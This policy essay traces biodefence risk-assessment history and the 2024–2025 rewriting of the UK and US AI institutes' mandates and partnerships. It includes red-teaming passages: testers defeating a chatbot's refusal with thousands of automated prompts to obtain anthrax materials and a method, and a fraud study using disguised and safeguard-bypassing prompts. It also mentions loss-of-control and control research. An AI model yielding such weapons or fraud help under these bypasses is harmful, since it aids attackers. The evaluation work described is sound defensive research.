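In April 2004 President Bush ordered DHS to assess biological threats every two years to guide government spending. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a contractor, carried out the first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, which DHS completed in 2006. The assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the number of deaths expected from each.

The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains the arithmetic. For each agent the analysts drew an event tree, a branching diagram of the ways an attack might unfold or fail. Experts estimated the probability of each branch, given the branches before it. Multiplying the probabilities along one complete path gave the probability of that scenario, p, and separate models estimated how many people it would kill, c. The agent's risk was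 the sum over all its scenarios:

risk = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + p₃c₃ + …

A typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and a death toll in the tens of thousands. At that probability, a scenario that killed 20,000 people would add 0.000002 expected deaths to the total, and the largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. The experts were unsure of their probabilities and gave ranges, so a computer repeated the calculation 500 times with different values from those ranges. DHS then divided every result by the same constant, chosen so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1.

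DHS asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to review the method. The review, National Research Council (2008), was severe. One complaint was that the final division hides improvements from officials. If two agents carry risks of 300 and 100 expected deaths, they score 0.75 and 0.25. If better hospitals then cut both death tolls to a third, the scores stay the same even though the country is safer. DHS had also left the constant it divided by out of its report, so the reviewers could not recover the real numbers or reproduce any result. Secrecy does not justify the omission, since DHS would have classified the figures either way.

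The committee's main objection was that a model with fixed probabilities doesn't account for terrorists' ability to switch targets when the government guards one kind better. The committee wanted the analysis to work out the attackers' likely choices, but DHS had asked experts to supply them at the start. Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, applied the method to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have given low odds to that combination of target and weapon, so the resulting risk would have looked insignificant.

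The assessment also contained mathematical mistakes. If each further attack in a series succeeds with probability λ, the expected number of attacks is 1/(1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25. When the committee pointed this out, Battelle sent a replacement formula that gave 91.

DHS rejected most of this in its rebuttal of the draft review (DHS 2008). It admitted one error but said this had not affected the results. It argued that intelligence analysts had already considered how terrorists think when estimating the probabilities. It also argued that the committee's preferred models assumed attackers who always know which plan would kill the most people. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the main one had confirmed 75% to 80% of the ranking. DHS had a reasonable case on the attackers' choices, and specialists in risk analysis disagreed among themselves.

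The two sides also disagreed about when the reviewers had been able to read the full assessment, which DHS had classified as secret. The committee's interim report called the method adequate but incomplete, and its final verdict was harsher. The committee explained the change by saying that it had relied on DHS's briefings for the interim report and had received the full document only afterwards. DHS replied that its security records showed copies going to the chair and another member in October 2006, months before the interim report came out.

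The rankings mattered because officials based spending on them. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported that the health department had based its drug and vaccine priorities largely on risk assessments by DHS and by its own staff, and had since put $4.3 billion into those priorities. A few months later, GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had used its assessments directly in only two of 12 plans for responding to an attack. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) found that most of DHS's risk models still could not be reproduced and were not transparent, but judged its flood and earthquake models to be near the state of the art. Those models can be checked against long records of real disasters. Bioterrorism has no comparably long record, so outside review of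 the method matters more.

### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread among people. The US government had partly funded both studies. One argument for the work was that it could help scientists recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses.

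Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. US officials then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review them. The government had created the board in 2004 to advise on research that others could misuse. In its only earlier case, a reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus, it had quickly supported publication, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) recount in *Restricted Science*. This time, in December 2011, the members voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, their main reason was that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the risk that someone would use the papers to do harm. The chair explained that people with a legitimate need should still get the full versions, according to *Principals, Agents, and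 the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*. The board had no legal power over the journals, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out.

After a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva in February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The US government then gave the board revised papers with more information about how the viruses spread. In March the board approved both in full, the Rotterdam paper by 12 votes to six. According to *One Study, Two Paths* (2012), the board reversed its position partly because most members now thought the research less dangerous than it had first seemed. They had also learned that redaction would not work, because no international system existed for passing the missing details to people who needed them. Ken Berns, a board member, said that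 "no agency was willing to take it on".

The second explanation is more troubling because it would have applied equally to a paper that really was too dangerous to publish. The board was also deciding after the experiments were over and reviewers and colleagues had seen the results. In 2007 it had proposed a system for catching such projects earlier, and *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* describes how successive administrations gave no official response until the bird flu dispute. In March 2012, in the same week as the board's second vote, the government issued rules for reviewing risky research that it funded. The redaction problem is easier for AI testers because the people who most need a withheld result usually work for the company that made the model, and testers can tell them directly.

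### Porton Down and the British strategies

The War Office opened a research station at Porton Down in Wiltshire in 1916 to study poison gas. Scientists there began work on biological weapons in 1940 and tested anthrax bombs on Gruinard, a Scottish island that stayed off limits until 1990. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s, but Porton's defensive work continued, much of it in secret. In 1953 Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old airman, died after scientists exposed him to nerve agent in an experiment. The first inquest, held in private, returned a verdict of misadventure. In 2004 a second jury found that he had died unlawfully.

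In 1979 the government moved Porton's main microbiology laboratory from the Ministry of Defence to the civilian public health service, and it now belongs to the UK Health Security Agency. The military side became part of the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) in 2001 and has more recently worked with the UK institute. Civilian and military scientists therefore study dangerous microbes on neighbouring sites, and the civilian laboratory has its own public health mission.

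The *2018 UK Biological Security Strategy* (UK Government, 2018) was the government's first overall plan for biological risks. It dealt with natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together, and the security minister and a health minister both signed the foreword. It also warned that security measures should not obstruct legitimate research. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, *2023 UK Biological Security Strategy* (Dowden, 2023), the deputy prime minister presented the next version as an update of the same framework with the lessons of Covid-19 added. The new aim was to make the country resilient to the whole range of biological threats by 2030.

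CSER, a Cambridge research centre on catastrophic risks, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the promise of clearer leadership and £1.5 billion a year, and urged ministers to sustain the funding. Ministers have reported publicly on progress, most recently in the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026).

### What Covid-19 tested

During the pandemic, biodefence spending was most useful in developing vaccines. BARDA paid for much of the American effort, and the Pentagon helped to run it. The Food and Drug Administration authorised the first vaccines under emergency powers. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* traces the origins of those powers to preparations for biological attack. In Britain the civilian laboratory at Porton Down tested blood samples from vaccine trials.

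Basic preparations were much weaker. The CDC's first test kits were faulty, and the US national stockpile soon ran short of masks. The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken up nearly half of the stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. This is the clearest sign that preparing for an attack displaced more ordinary needs, although health officials could also have asked Congress for more masks. Britain had a strategy that covered natural outbreaks, but more than 200,000 people there still died in the pandemic. Its public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, influenza.

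Covid-19 did not test whether either government could deter a deliberate attack or trace the attacker. The absence of another attack like the anthrax letters also does not establish whether the spending worked, because such attacks were already very rare before 2001.

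## How both mandates were rewritten, October 2024 to July 2025

The British and American governments rewrote their AI institutes' mandates based on test results and forecasts of what models would soon be able to do. They did so without a deadly attack like the one that preceded Congress's expansion of biodefence. The American change began under President Biden, before the institute was renamed.

### Biden's memorandum and the TRAINS Taskforce

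Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated 24 October, made the US centre the government's main contact for companies that volunteered their models for testing. The centre was to lead unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and "system autonomy", which overlaps with loss of control. The centre had 180 days to seek tests of at least two unreleased models. Testers would check, among other things, whether a model could act maliciously on its own or automate the building of other dangerous models. Testing was also to address privacy, discrimination, bias and freedom of expression, but only "as appropriate".

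Classified testing went to larger agencies. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking ability, and the Department of Energy had the same time to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The Energy and Homeland Security departments and the US centre had 210 days to plan classified tests for biological and chemical threats. They had to consider how to stop anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development, a problem that secret biodefence work had already raised in 2001.

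The memorandum required every agency that tested AI models to send its results to the US centre within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed. The centre, which had around a dozen staff, would therefore collect the findings of the NSA and the nuclear laboratories. It also had to summarise its own findings for the president at least once a year, and the memorandum did not require a public version.

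All the deadlines for testing fell after Biden left office in January 2025. The US centre published one more evaluation before then, of OpenAI's o1 model. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) lists the areas the evaluation covered as cyber, biology, and software and AI development, with harms to society again missing.

The US centre launched the TRAINS Taskforce on 20 November 2024 to put the memorandum into practice across government. Its founding members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Energy Department's laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (with its cybersecurity agency, CISA) and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Together they were to develop tests and run exercises in which they attacked AI models. Their work covered nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical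 infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

When the taskforce launched, NIST named six participating departments and agencies, counting the NSA separately from the Pentagon. By May 2026, more than ten were participating. The taskforce is the clearest case of security work that began under President Biden and grew under President Trump, although the number of members doesn't measure how many models they tested.

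### Peter Kyle's three accounts of the British change

On 14 February 2025 Kyle announced the UK institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference, in the same week as an international AI summit in Paris. JD Vance, the American vice-president, said at the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025). Britain and the US both declined to sign the summit's declaration.

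The Ada Lovelace Institute linked the new name to the refusal to sign, in a statement quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The timing makes American influence plausible but doesn't prove it, and Kyle gave other reasons. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he argued that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it, so testing for serious risks would help the economy grow. He also thought the new name matched what most people would expect such a body to do.

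He cited the institute's own results. In 2024, models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time, and testers found ways past the safeguards of every model they tried. These were good reasons to do more security testing, although Brookings mentions a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND suggesting that the models of the time might help unskilled attackers no more than the internet did.

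Neither finding explains why work on bias had to stop. Kyle said it was because the institute's staff were scientists and should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. But the institute's 2023 study of career advice had measured how differently a model treated richer and poorer teenagers. Staff could keep measuring such differences and leave ministers to decide which were acceptable.

Kyle gave loss of control a prominent place in the speech, calling it "catastrophic" and saying it must be avoided at all costs. The UK government's press release that day listed weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, but did not mention loss of control. Fraud and child sexual abuse were the main additions to the institute's remit, and a new criminal misuse team was to study them with the Home Office. The institute would also work more closely with Dstl and the NCSC.

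Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the institute "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". His department would instead deal with those through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias, and its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations are adopting AI responsibly. As he described them, neither programme would test frontier models for bias before release.

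Kyle's (2025) written statement to Parliament on the same day, *AI Security Institute*, went further and presented the new name as a better description of "the priorities they have always focussed on". Both the letter and the statement kept loss of control in the remit, though in milder words than the speech. They quoted a warning from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks may come "from the models themselves".

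The earlier documents contradict the word "always". At the 2023 launch the UK government promised to explore all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to losing control of AI completely. Three months later the UK AI Safety Institute was still expanding its evaluations of impacts on society. Kyle was more accurate when he wrote that the work "doesn't centre on" bias, since societal impacts were only one of four areas.

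Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" holds on paper for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but fails for bias. In the February 2025 documents, he neither kept nor excluded manipulation, privacy and psychological effects, so it is unclear whether the promise holds for them. The AI Security Institute now lists research on how AI could influence people's views, but does not include bias among its examples.

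The institute may also have changed its policy on publishing test results. In 2024 it planned to publish a selection of them. Kyle told the conference that he had instructed the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and that "we can't discuss these results publicly" but would share them with allies. The written statement included the promise to allies but not the remark about the public, so it is unclear whether Kyle was announcing a new rule or only being cautious about foreign models.

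### The US centre's new name and tasks

The US centre's survival was in doubt before it had a new mandate. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made "global AI dominance" American policy and required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. That included the October memorandum, which Biden had written to fulfil one of his own order's instructions.

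The US centre remained in place after the revocation, but in February Axios reported that the administration planned to dismiss probationary employees at NIST. Most of the centre's staff were on probation because it was so new. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) put the possible losses at up to 500 of about 3,400 NIST employees. Elizabeth Kelly, the centre's director, had announced her departure two weeks earlier.

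Its defenders argued that the cuts would harm national security. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the cuts "a gift to China". Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had already praised NIST at his confirmation hearing and wanted AI standards modelled on its voluntary approach to cybersecurity.

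Members of both parties in Congress had earlier supported renaming the AI Safety Institute. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, planned to reintroduce a bill to create a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In late May the administration was preparing to call the institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, and an early draft of the announcement gave it largely the same duties as before, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The administration dropped "Safety" from the name within days.

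Lutnick announced the final version on 3 June. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The complaint is hard to apply to the US centre, which had no regulatory powers.

The centre kept most of its security role. It remained part of NIST and the industry's main contact in government. It would continue to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, work with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, and help write voluntary standards.

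The new tasks were about foreign competition. The centre would compare American models with those of "adversary" countries, study how widely people were adopting foreign models, and look for backdoors (hidden ways for an outsider to control or exploit a system). Abroad, it would oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and help secure American dominance of international standards. A year earlier, NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* had set out plans for a global scientific network of safety institutes.

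In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched OpenAI's o1, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, according to Brookings. This helps to explain the interest in foreign models. Kyle also mentioned DeepSeek at the start of his Munich speech.

Lutnick's list left out bias, privacy and civil rights. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* points out that the list also omitted the labelling of AI-generated content, which Kelly had described as a focus in 2024. "System autonomy" was missing too. The list of examples was open-ended, but the centre was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", so officials could exclude loss of control if they thought the evidence for it was too weak.

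### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which contains the text, mentions the US centre in more than a dozen recommended actions. The most important for testing was that the centre should lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with the models' developers and with agencies that know about weapons and hacking. Because American models were ahead, their dangers would probably show what adversaries' models could soon do.

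The plan also repeated Lutnick's instruction to look for backdoors and other weaknesses in adversaries' models. The US centre was to work with intelligence agencies to collect information about foreign AI projects, help them write a standard for reliable AI, and convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare testing methods. Agencies were to recruit leading AI researchers so the government could keep doing this work.

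Research relevant to loss of control returned in the plan, on the grounds that the armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to run a programme with the US centre and the National Science Foundation on interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), control (keeping a system within the limits people set) and robustness. Such research would be useful both for preventing mission failures and for dealing with models that resist correction.

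Testing for bias also returned, but selectively. Under the plan, the US centre was to check Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. NIST was also to remove references to misinformation, climate change and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI, though CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* notes that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation. The plan gave the study of AI's effects on jobs to the Labor Department and the statistical agencies.

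The following table compares what each government wrote about its institute's work before and after the change.

| Subject | UK, 2023–24 | UK, February 2025 | US, 2024 | US, June and July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and cyber misuse | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| Loss of control | Included | In the speech, letter and statement, but not the press release | Included as "system autonomy" | Absent in June; related research in July |
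| Bias | Included | Excluded | "As appropriate" | Only censorship and party talking points in Chinese models |
| Manipulation, privacy and psychological effects | Included | Not mentioned | Privacy, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Crimes against individuals | Cybercrime | Fraud and child sexual abuse added | Guidance on harassment and impersonation | Not mentioned |
| Foreign models | Any advanced model | Models from any country | Not singled out | A main task |
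| Other governments | Share results where safe | Share results with allies | Build a network of institutes | Oppose foreign regulation and lead on standards |

The American mandate changed more than the British one. The British government explicitly removed one subject and added crime. The US government removed every harm to society that Biden had listed and gave the centre a role in economic competition with China.

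### The case for a security mandate

Supporters of the change mostly made practical arguments. A Brookings article argued that the name "safety" was misleading because it made people think of machines escaping human control, which the article dismissed as fantasy. It argued that the new British name drew attention to the real work on weapons and hacking. It also called for Congress to make the US centre permanent by law, fund it properly and staff it with nonpartisan experts. But the article counted fairness and the management of harmful bias as parts of trustworthy AI, so it supports the new name better than the narrower remit.

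A security mandate could also give testers better access to secrets. The UK government had cited such access in 2023 as a reason for doing the tests itself. Ian Hogarth, the UK institute's chair, welcomed closer ties with the national security agencies as the next stage of the same work. Carson, quoted by MacKenzie in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, didn't mind what the British government called the institute as long as the work continued. He thought safety and security depended on each other.

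If these arguments were right, both institutes should have kept or increased their funding and staff in later budgets. Developers should still be handing over unreleased models, and testers should have used classified knowledge to build more realistic tests. Politicians from different parties should have been willing to give the institutes a permanent legal basis. The supporters argued for a specialist testing body, so larger budgets for the NSA or GCHQ would not be enough to confirm their case.

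The Action Plan won some support from people worried about extreme risks. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) welcomed the plan's section on frontier testing but thought the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out.

### The case against

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected most directly to the loss of work on bias. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that the government might leave "a whole range of harms" unaddressed and that public opinion could turn against AI as a result. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. His argument implies that research on these harms would shrink at the AI Security Institute and that no other public body would fully replace it. Kyle's letter implies that other programmes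 in his department would fill the gap, so their record is a fair test of both views.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) argued in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* that the American change put speed and competitiveness ahead of public accountability. They noted that OpenAI had asked in March for the institute to become a single "front door" to government for AI companies. But Biden's memorandum had already made the institute the companies' main contact, which weakens the request as evidence of industry influence.

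Carvão and colleagues also analysed 10,068 public comments on the Action Plan. Nearly 94% of the responses from civil society stressed the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of those from large technology companies favoured faster development. The commenters chose to write in, and they were writing about AI policy in general, so their responses can't show what the public wanted from the US centre. The argument about competition is easier to test, because if it is right, the centre's published work after June 2025 should have concentrated on the faults of Chinese models, with less about dangerous abilities in American ones.

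In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) worried about AI that the armed forces would use. She welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would examine such systems, but feared that it would approve them after superficial checks. She wanted evaluators kept apart from industry partnerships, which both institutes depended on for access to models. In the US, evaluating military AI was outside the centre's remit, because Biden's memorandum had left each agency to evaluate the AI it might use for national security. If she is right, military systems will receive favourable assessments with little published evidence behind them.

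Some critics wanted a broader study of harm, but Bhatti complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks when it could have created an institute to promote good uses of AI.

Supporters of a security mandate disagreed about loss of control over AI. Brookings considered it a distraction, whereas Kyle told defence and security officials that it would be catastrophic. If the Brookings view had prevailed, work on loss of control should have faded in both countries. On Kyle's view, that work should have grown in Britain as models became able to act on their own.

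## The British institute's defence, intelligence and Home Office partners since 2025

When Peter Kyle renamed the UK institute in February 2025, he promised closer work with Dstl, the NCSC, the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR) and the Home Office. Some of these ties already existed. The government's November 2024 launch text for LASR, carried by Defence Online, listed the institute and Dstl among the laboratory's partners. Since the announcement, the work on crime and hacking has led to publications, but there is almost no public record of the work with Dstl.

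### Dstl

Dstl runs the military laboratories at Porton Down. It can handle dangerous chemicals and microbes safely, and its staff know what makes a weapon work or fail. Machine learning researchers in Westminster can check a model's laboratory advice against the literature but need help judging whether the advice would work in practice.

Kyle told the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute's staff "collaborate closely" with Dstl on assessing "dual-use" science, meaning abilities that could help with both ordinary research and weapons. He wrote in the present tense, so the work had probably begun before the renaming. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* also lists Dstl as a partner and names dual-use science as one of six areas of risk, but the institute chose not to include details of that work.

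The best indirect evidence is a 2026 job advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. The advert lists experience at Dstl or the Ministry of Defence as an advantage, along with experience at health bodies, universities and biotech companies. Recruits must pass Developed Vetting, the clearance for regular access to top secret material. The team expected to work more closely with the security services over the following year than ever before.

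The advert shows that the team handles secret material and wants more of it, but not that Dstl has run any particular experiment for the institute. It mentions outside laboratory work to check a model's predictions, but only "where appropriate" and without naming a laboratory. The two organisations do not appear to have published anything together.

### The NCSC and GCHQ

The NCSC and its parent agency, GCHQ, know how real attackers operate, and the institute uses that knowledge to decide what to test. According to its research agenda, the institute works with the NCSC and LASR to identify ways AI could cause serious harm through hacking. Its staff then work out which skills a model would need in each case and build tests for them. In an interview for BCS's *Securing the age of AI*, an NCSC representative said the institute was largely responsible for AI safety testing in government. The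 NCSC joins in where the work overlaps with its own, particularly on models that can hack and on the strength of their safeguards.

Adam Beaumont, previously a senior AI official at GCHQ, was running the institute by the end of 2025. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, also mentions institute staff recruited from the intelligence agencies.

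In spring 2026 the institute and the NCSC jointly wrote a blog post, which the institute introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*. The post advised organisations on using AI to strengthen their systems, spot intruders and respond to attacks, but included no test results. Beaumont (2025) reported "multiple exercises and briefings" with national security partners in *Our 2025 year in review*, but did not say who took part or what they practised.

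By October 2026 the two bodies were studying how the government should respond to an incident involving AI agents. Such an incident could spread faster than the emergencies officials usually plan for. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) described the work as under way and gave no findings. It is also unclear whether GCHQ tests the same models separately, or which unpublished results it receives from the institute.

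### The Laboratory for AI Security Research

The government launched LASR at a NATO cyber defence conference on 25 November 2024, with £8.2 million from its Integrated Security Fund, according to LASR (2024). It is a partnership of government bodies, universities and companies. Plexal's *A public-private partnership dedicated to advancing AI security for UK national security* gives its mission as reducing risks "to and from AI". Risks to AI include attacks on AI systems. Risks from AI are the institute's subject, and the telecoms.com article *UK points LASR at AI-based threats to national security* remarked at the launch that the work of LASR and the institute seemed to overlap considerably.

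Even the partnership's membership is unclear. The launch text included the institute and Dstl, but the University of Oxford's *New national laboratory partnership for AI security research* omits both. Oxford may have counted the institute as part of DSIT, its parent department, which Oxford does list. That would not explain why Dstl is missing, since it belongs to the Ministry of Defence.

LASR's help in choosing hacking scenarios is the only specific contribution the institute has described. LASR has also announced research with GCHQ, the NCSC and the technology company Cisco, separate from the institute's testing.

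### The Home Office and the criminal misuse team

The Home Office is responsible for policing and criminal law in England and Wales. It gives the institute access to people who investigate fraud and abuse, and it can change the law when the law hinders testing. On 24 February 2025 Kyle told the committee chair that he had launched the joint team, but in his written statement that day he promised that the institute would launch it.

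The AI Security Institute's criminal misuse team studies how criminals, or people who want to disrupt society, could use AI. A 2025 job advert, *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist*, placed the team under Chris Summerfield, the director of research on societal impacts. The institute wanted candidates who had studied subjects such as scams, terrorism, radicalisation and influence operations. It has not published the team's size, but *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* shows that it was recruiting a leader, a scientist and an engineer for the work, which suggests that the team was still small.

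#### The fraud study

An early test by the institute measured only whether models would answer single written requests for help with crime, such as how to hide embezzlement from auditors. The team's main published study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), is more realistic. It tested 14 language models on romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios and helped to write the marking scheme.

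The researchers divided each fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote two questions for each stage. In one version of the questions they stated the criminal purpose openly, and in another they disguised it, for instance as research for a security presentation. They also varied the criminal's technical skill and tried simple instructions for bypassing safeguards. They ran 1,674 12-question conversations, which gave them 20,088 responses to mark.

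GPT-4.1, a language model, marked each response on two six-point scales. The first measured whether the response contained material that a criminal could use, and the second whether it offered more than a web search would. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and human experts on the first scale was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.85 between the experts. On the second scale, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

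Of all the responses, 88.5% were refusals or too general to use, and 5.6% contained something ready to use. That share rose to 22.5% for two models whose safeguards had been deliberately removed. Disguised questions got more help than openly criminal ones. Mai and colleagues concluded that text models gave fraudsters little extra help unless the fraudsters worked hard to get past the safeguards.

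The institute's own summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, went further, attributing the most helpful responses "almost entirely" to models with weakened or missing safeguards. The paper's figures for information don't fit this claim well. The two uncensored models scored highly on 10.7% of responses, against 7.5% for all 14 models together, so most of the high scores very probably came from the other 12.

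The study also had no human participants. Experts estimated what a web search would provide, so the study measured the quality of the answers rather than uplift. The questions were fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster could adapt to each reply. The researchers tested only text, although cloned voices and faked video may matter more in an impersonation scam. The team has said it plans to test images, audio and video, and to compare people using AI with people using only the internet.

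#### Child sexual abuse material

British law made it a crime to create child sexual abuse images for any reason, so developers could not legally test whether their models would produce them. On 12 November 2025 the government proposed an exception that would let the technology secretary and the home secretary authorise companies and charities to run such tests (UK government, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). In a letter titled *Crime and Policing Bill* (2025), Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, extended the exception to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

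In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute says it "helped to shape" this legislation. The government's announcement does not mention the institute, so the extent of its influence is uncertain. Its next task was to help the Home Office design the conditions for testing, including ways to prevent leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing.

The institute also wrote a safety protocol with Thorn, a child protection organisation. The protocol recommends precautions for developers and for the websites that host models, and identifies unsolved problems, such as reliably finding abuse images in training data. A job advert from late 2025, WeAreDevelopers' *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, had listed such protocols as example projects, along with screening tools for hosting sites and ways to track the small add-on files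 that adapt image models to produce abuse material. Only the protocol has clearly been made public.

The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the UK government's guide to the legislation, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The Act also makes it an offence to make, possess or supply a tool designed to generate child abuse images, with up to five years in prison, though that offence was not yet in force when the Act passed. Ministers had announced the plan for the offence before they announced the team, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, so the idea did not come from the team.

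This is the best-documented of the four partnerships. The fraud study and the protocol are public, and the institute has a defined role in implementing a new law. It is less clear what data the police provide. Mai and colleagues used incident reports and expert advice, and the institute has described analysing anonymised, openly available records of how people use AI. The institute planned to study criminal requests with developers and the police, but has not disclosed whether it receives case files.

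### How a finding reaches a developer and a security agency

The Star reports that in May 2026 four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a method. The institute reports such failures to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells the institute what it has done. If the developer has not yet released the model, the public may never encounter the flaw.

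The institute also shares findings with policymakers, national security partners and the US government, who need different information than developers do. A developer needs the exact prompts that defeated its safeguards, while the NCSC needs to know which attacks are becoming easier and who should prepare for them.

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the US with access to it. The institute published its findings on the model's hacking ability six days later. On 15 April the UK government sent business leaders an open letter warning them to expect rapid progress in such abilities over the next year. The letter cited the institute as the source of the government's independent assessments and directed companies to the NCSC's advice. The finding reached businesses within days, but the letter doesn't show what the institute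 told GCHQ in private.

The testers have had no comparable way to learn about real incidents. In March 2026 an MP asked how the institute systematically learned about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. The AI minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described cooperation with developers and advice to other departments but named no reporting system. Seven months later the Cabinet Office was still considering how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses.

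### A civilian body with security partners

The institute is a directorate of DSIT, so it answers to ministers. Its civilian status matters mainly because it does not answer to GCHQ or the Ministry of Defence. Ministers have pushed the Turing Institute, Britain's civilian national institute for AI, further towards defence. Clark (2025), a junior technology minister, confirmed in the written answer *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* that the technology secretary wanted the Turing Institute to shift towards national security, defence and sovereignty. Clark described the AI Security Institute's job as researching risks and ways to reduce them.

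The institute still publishes research and gives away software. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that other countries' institutes and independent testers use Inspect, its testing framework. Its civilian status probably makes this easier, though the NCSC also publishes a great deal from inside GCHQ. The institute's security partnerships have also changed who can work there. Developed Vetting usually requires around ten years of residence in Britain, which excludes many foreign specialists from the biological work.

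The law also treats the institute differently from the agencies. The new offence on tools for generating child abuse images has a specific defence for staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ acting in their official roles, and another for the media regulator, Ofcom. The clause does not mention the institute, so its staff would presumably have to rely on the general defence for people working to prevent or investigate crime.

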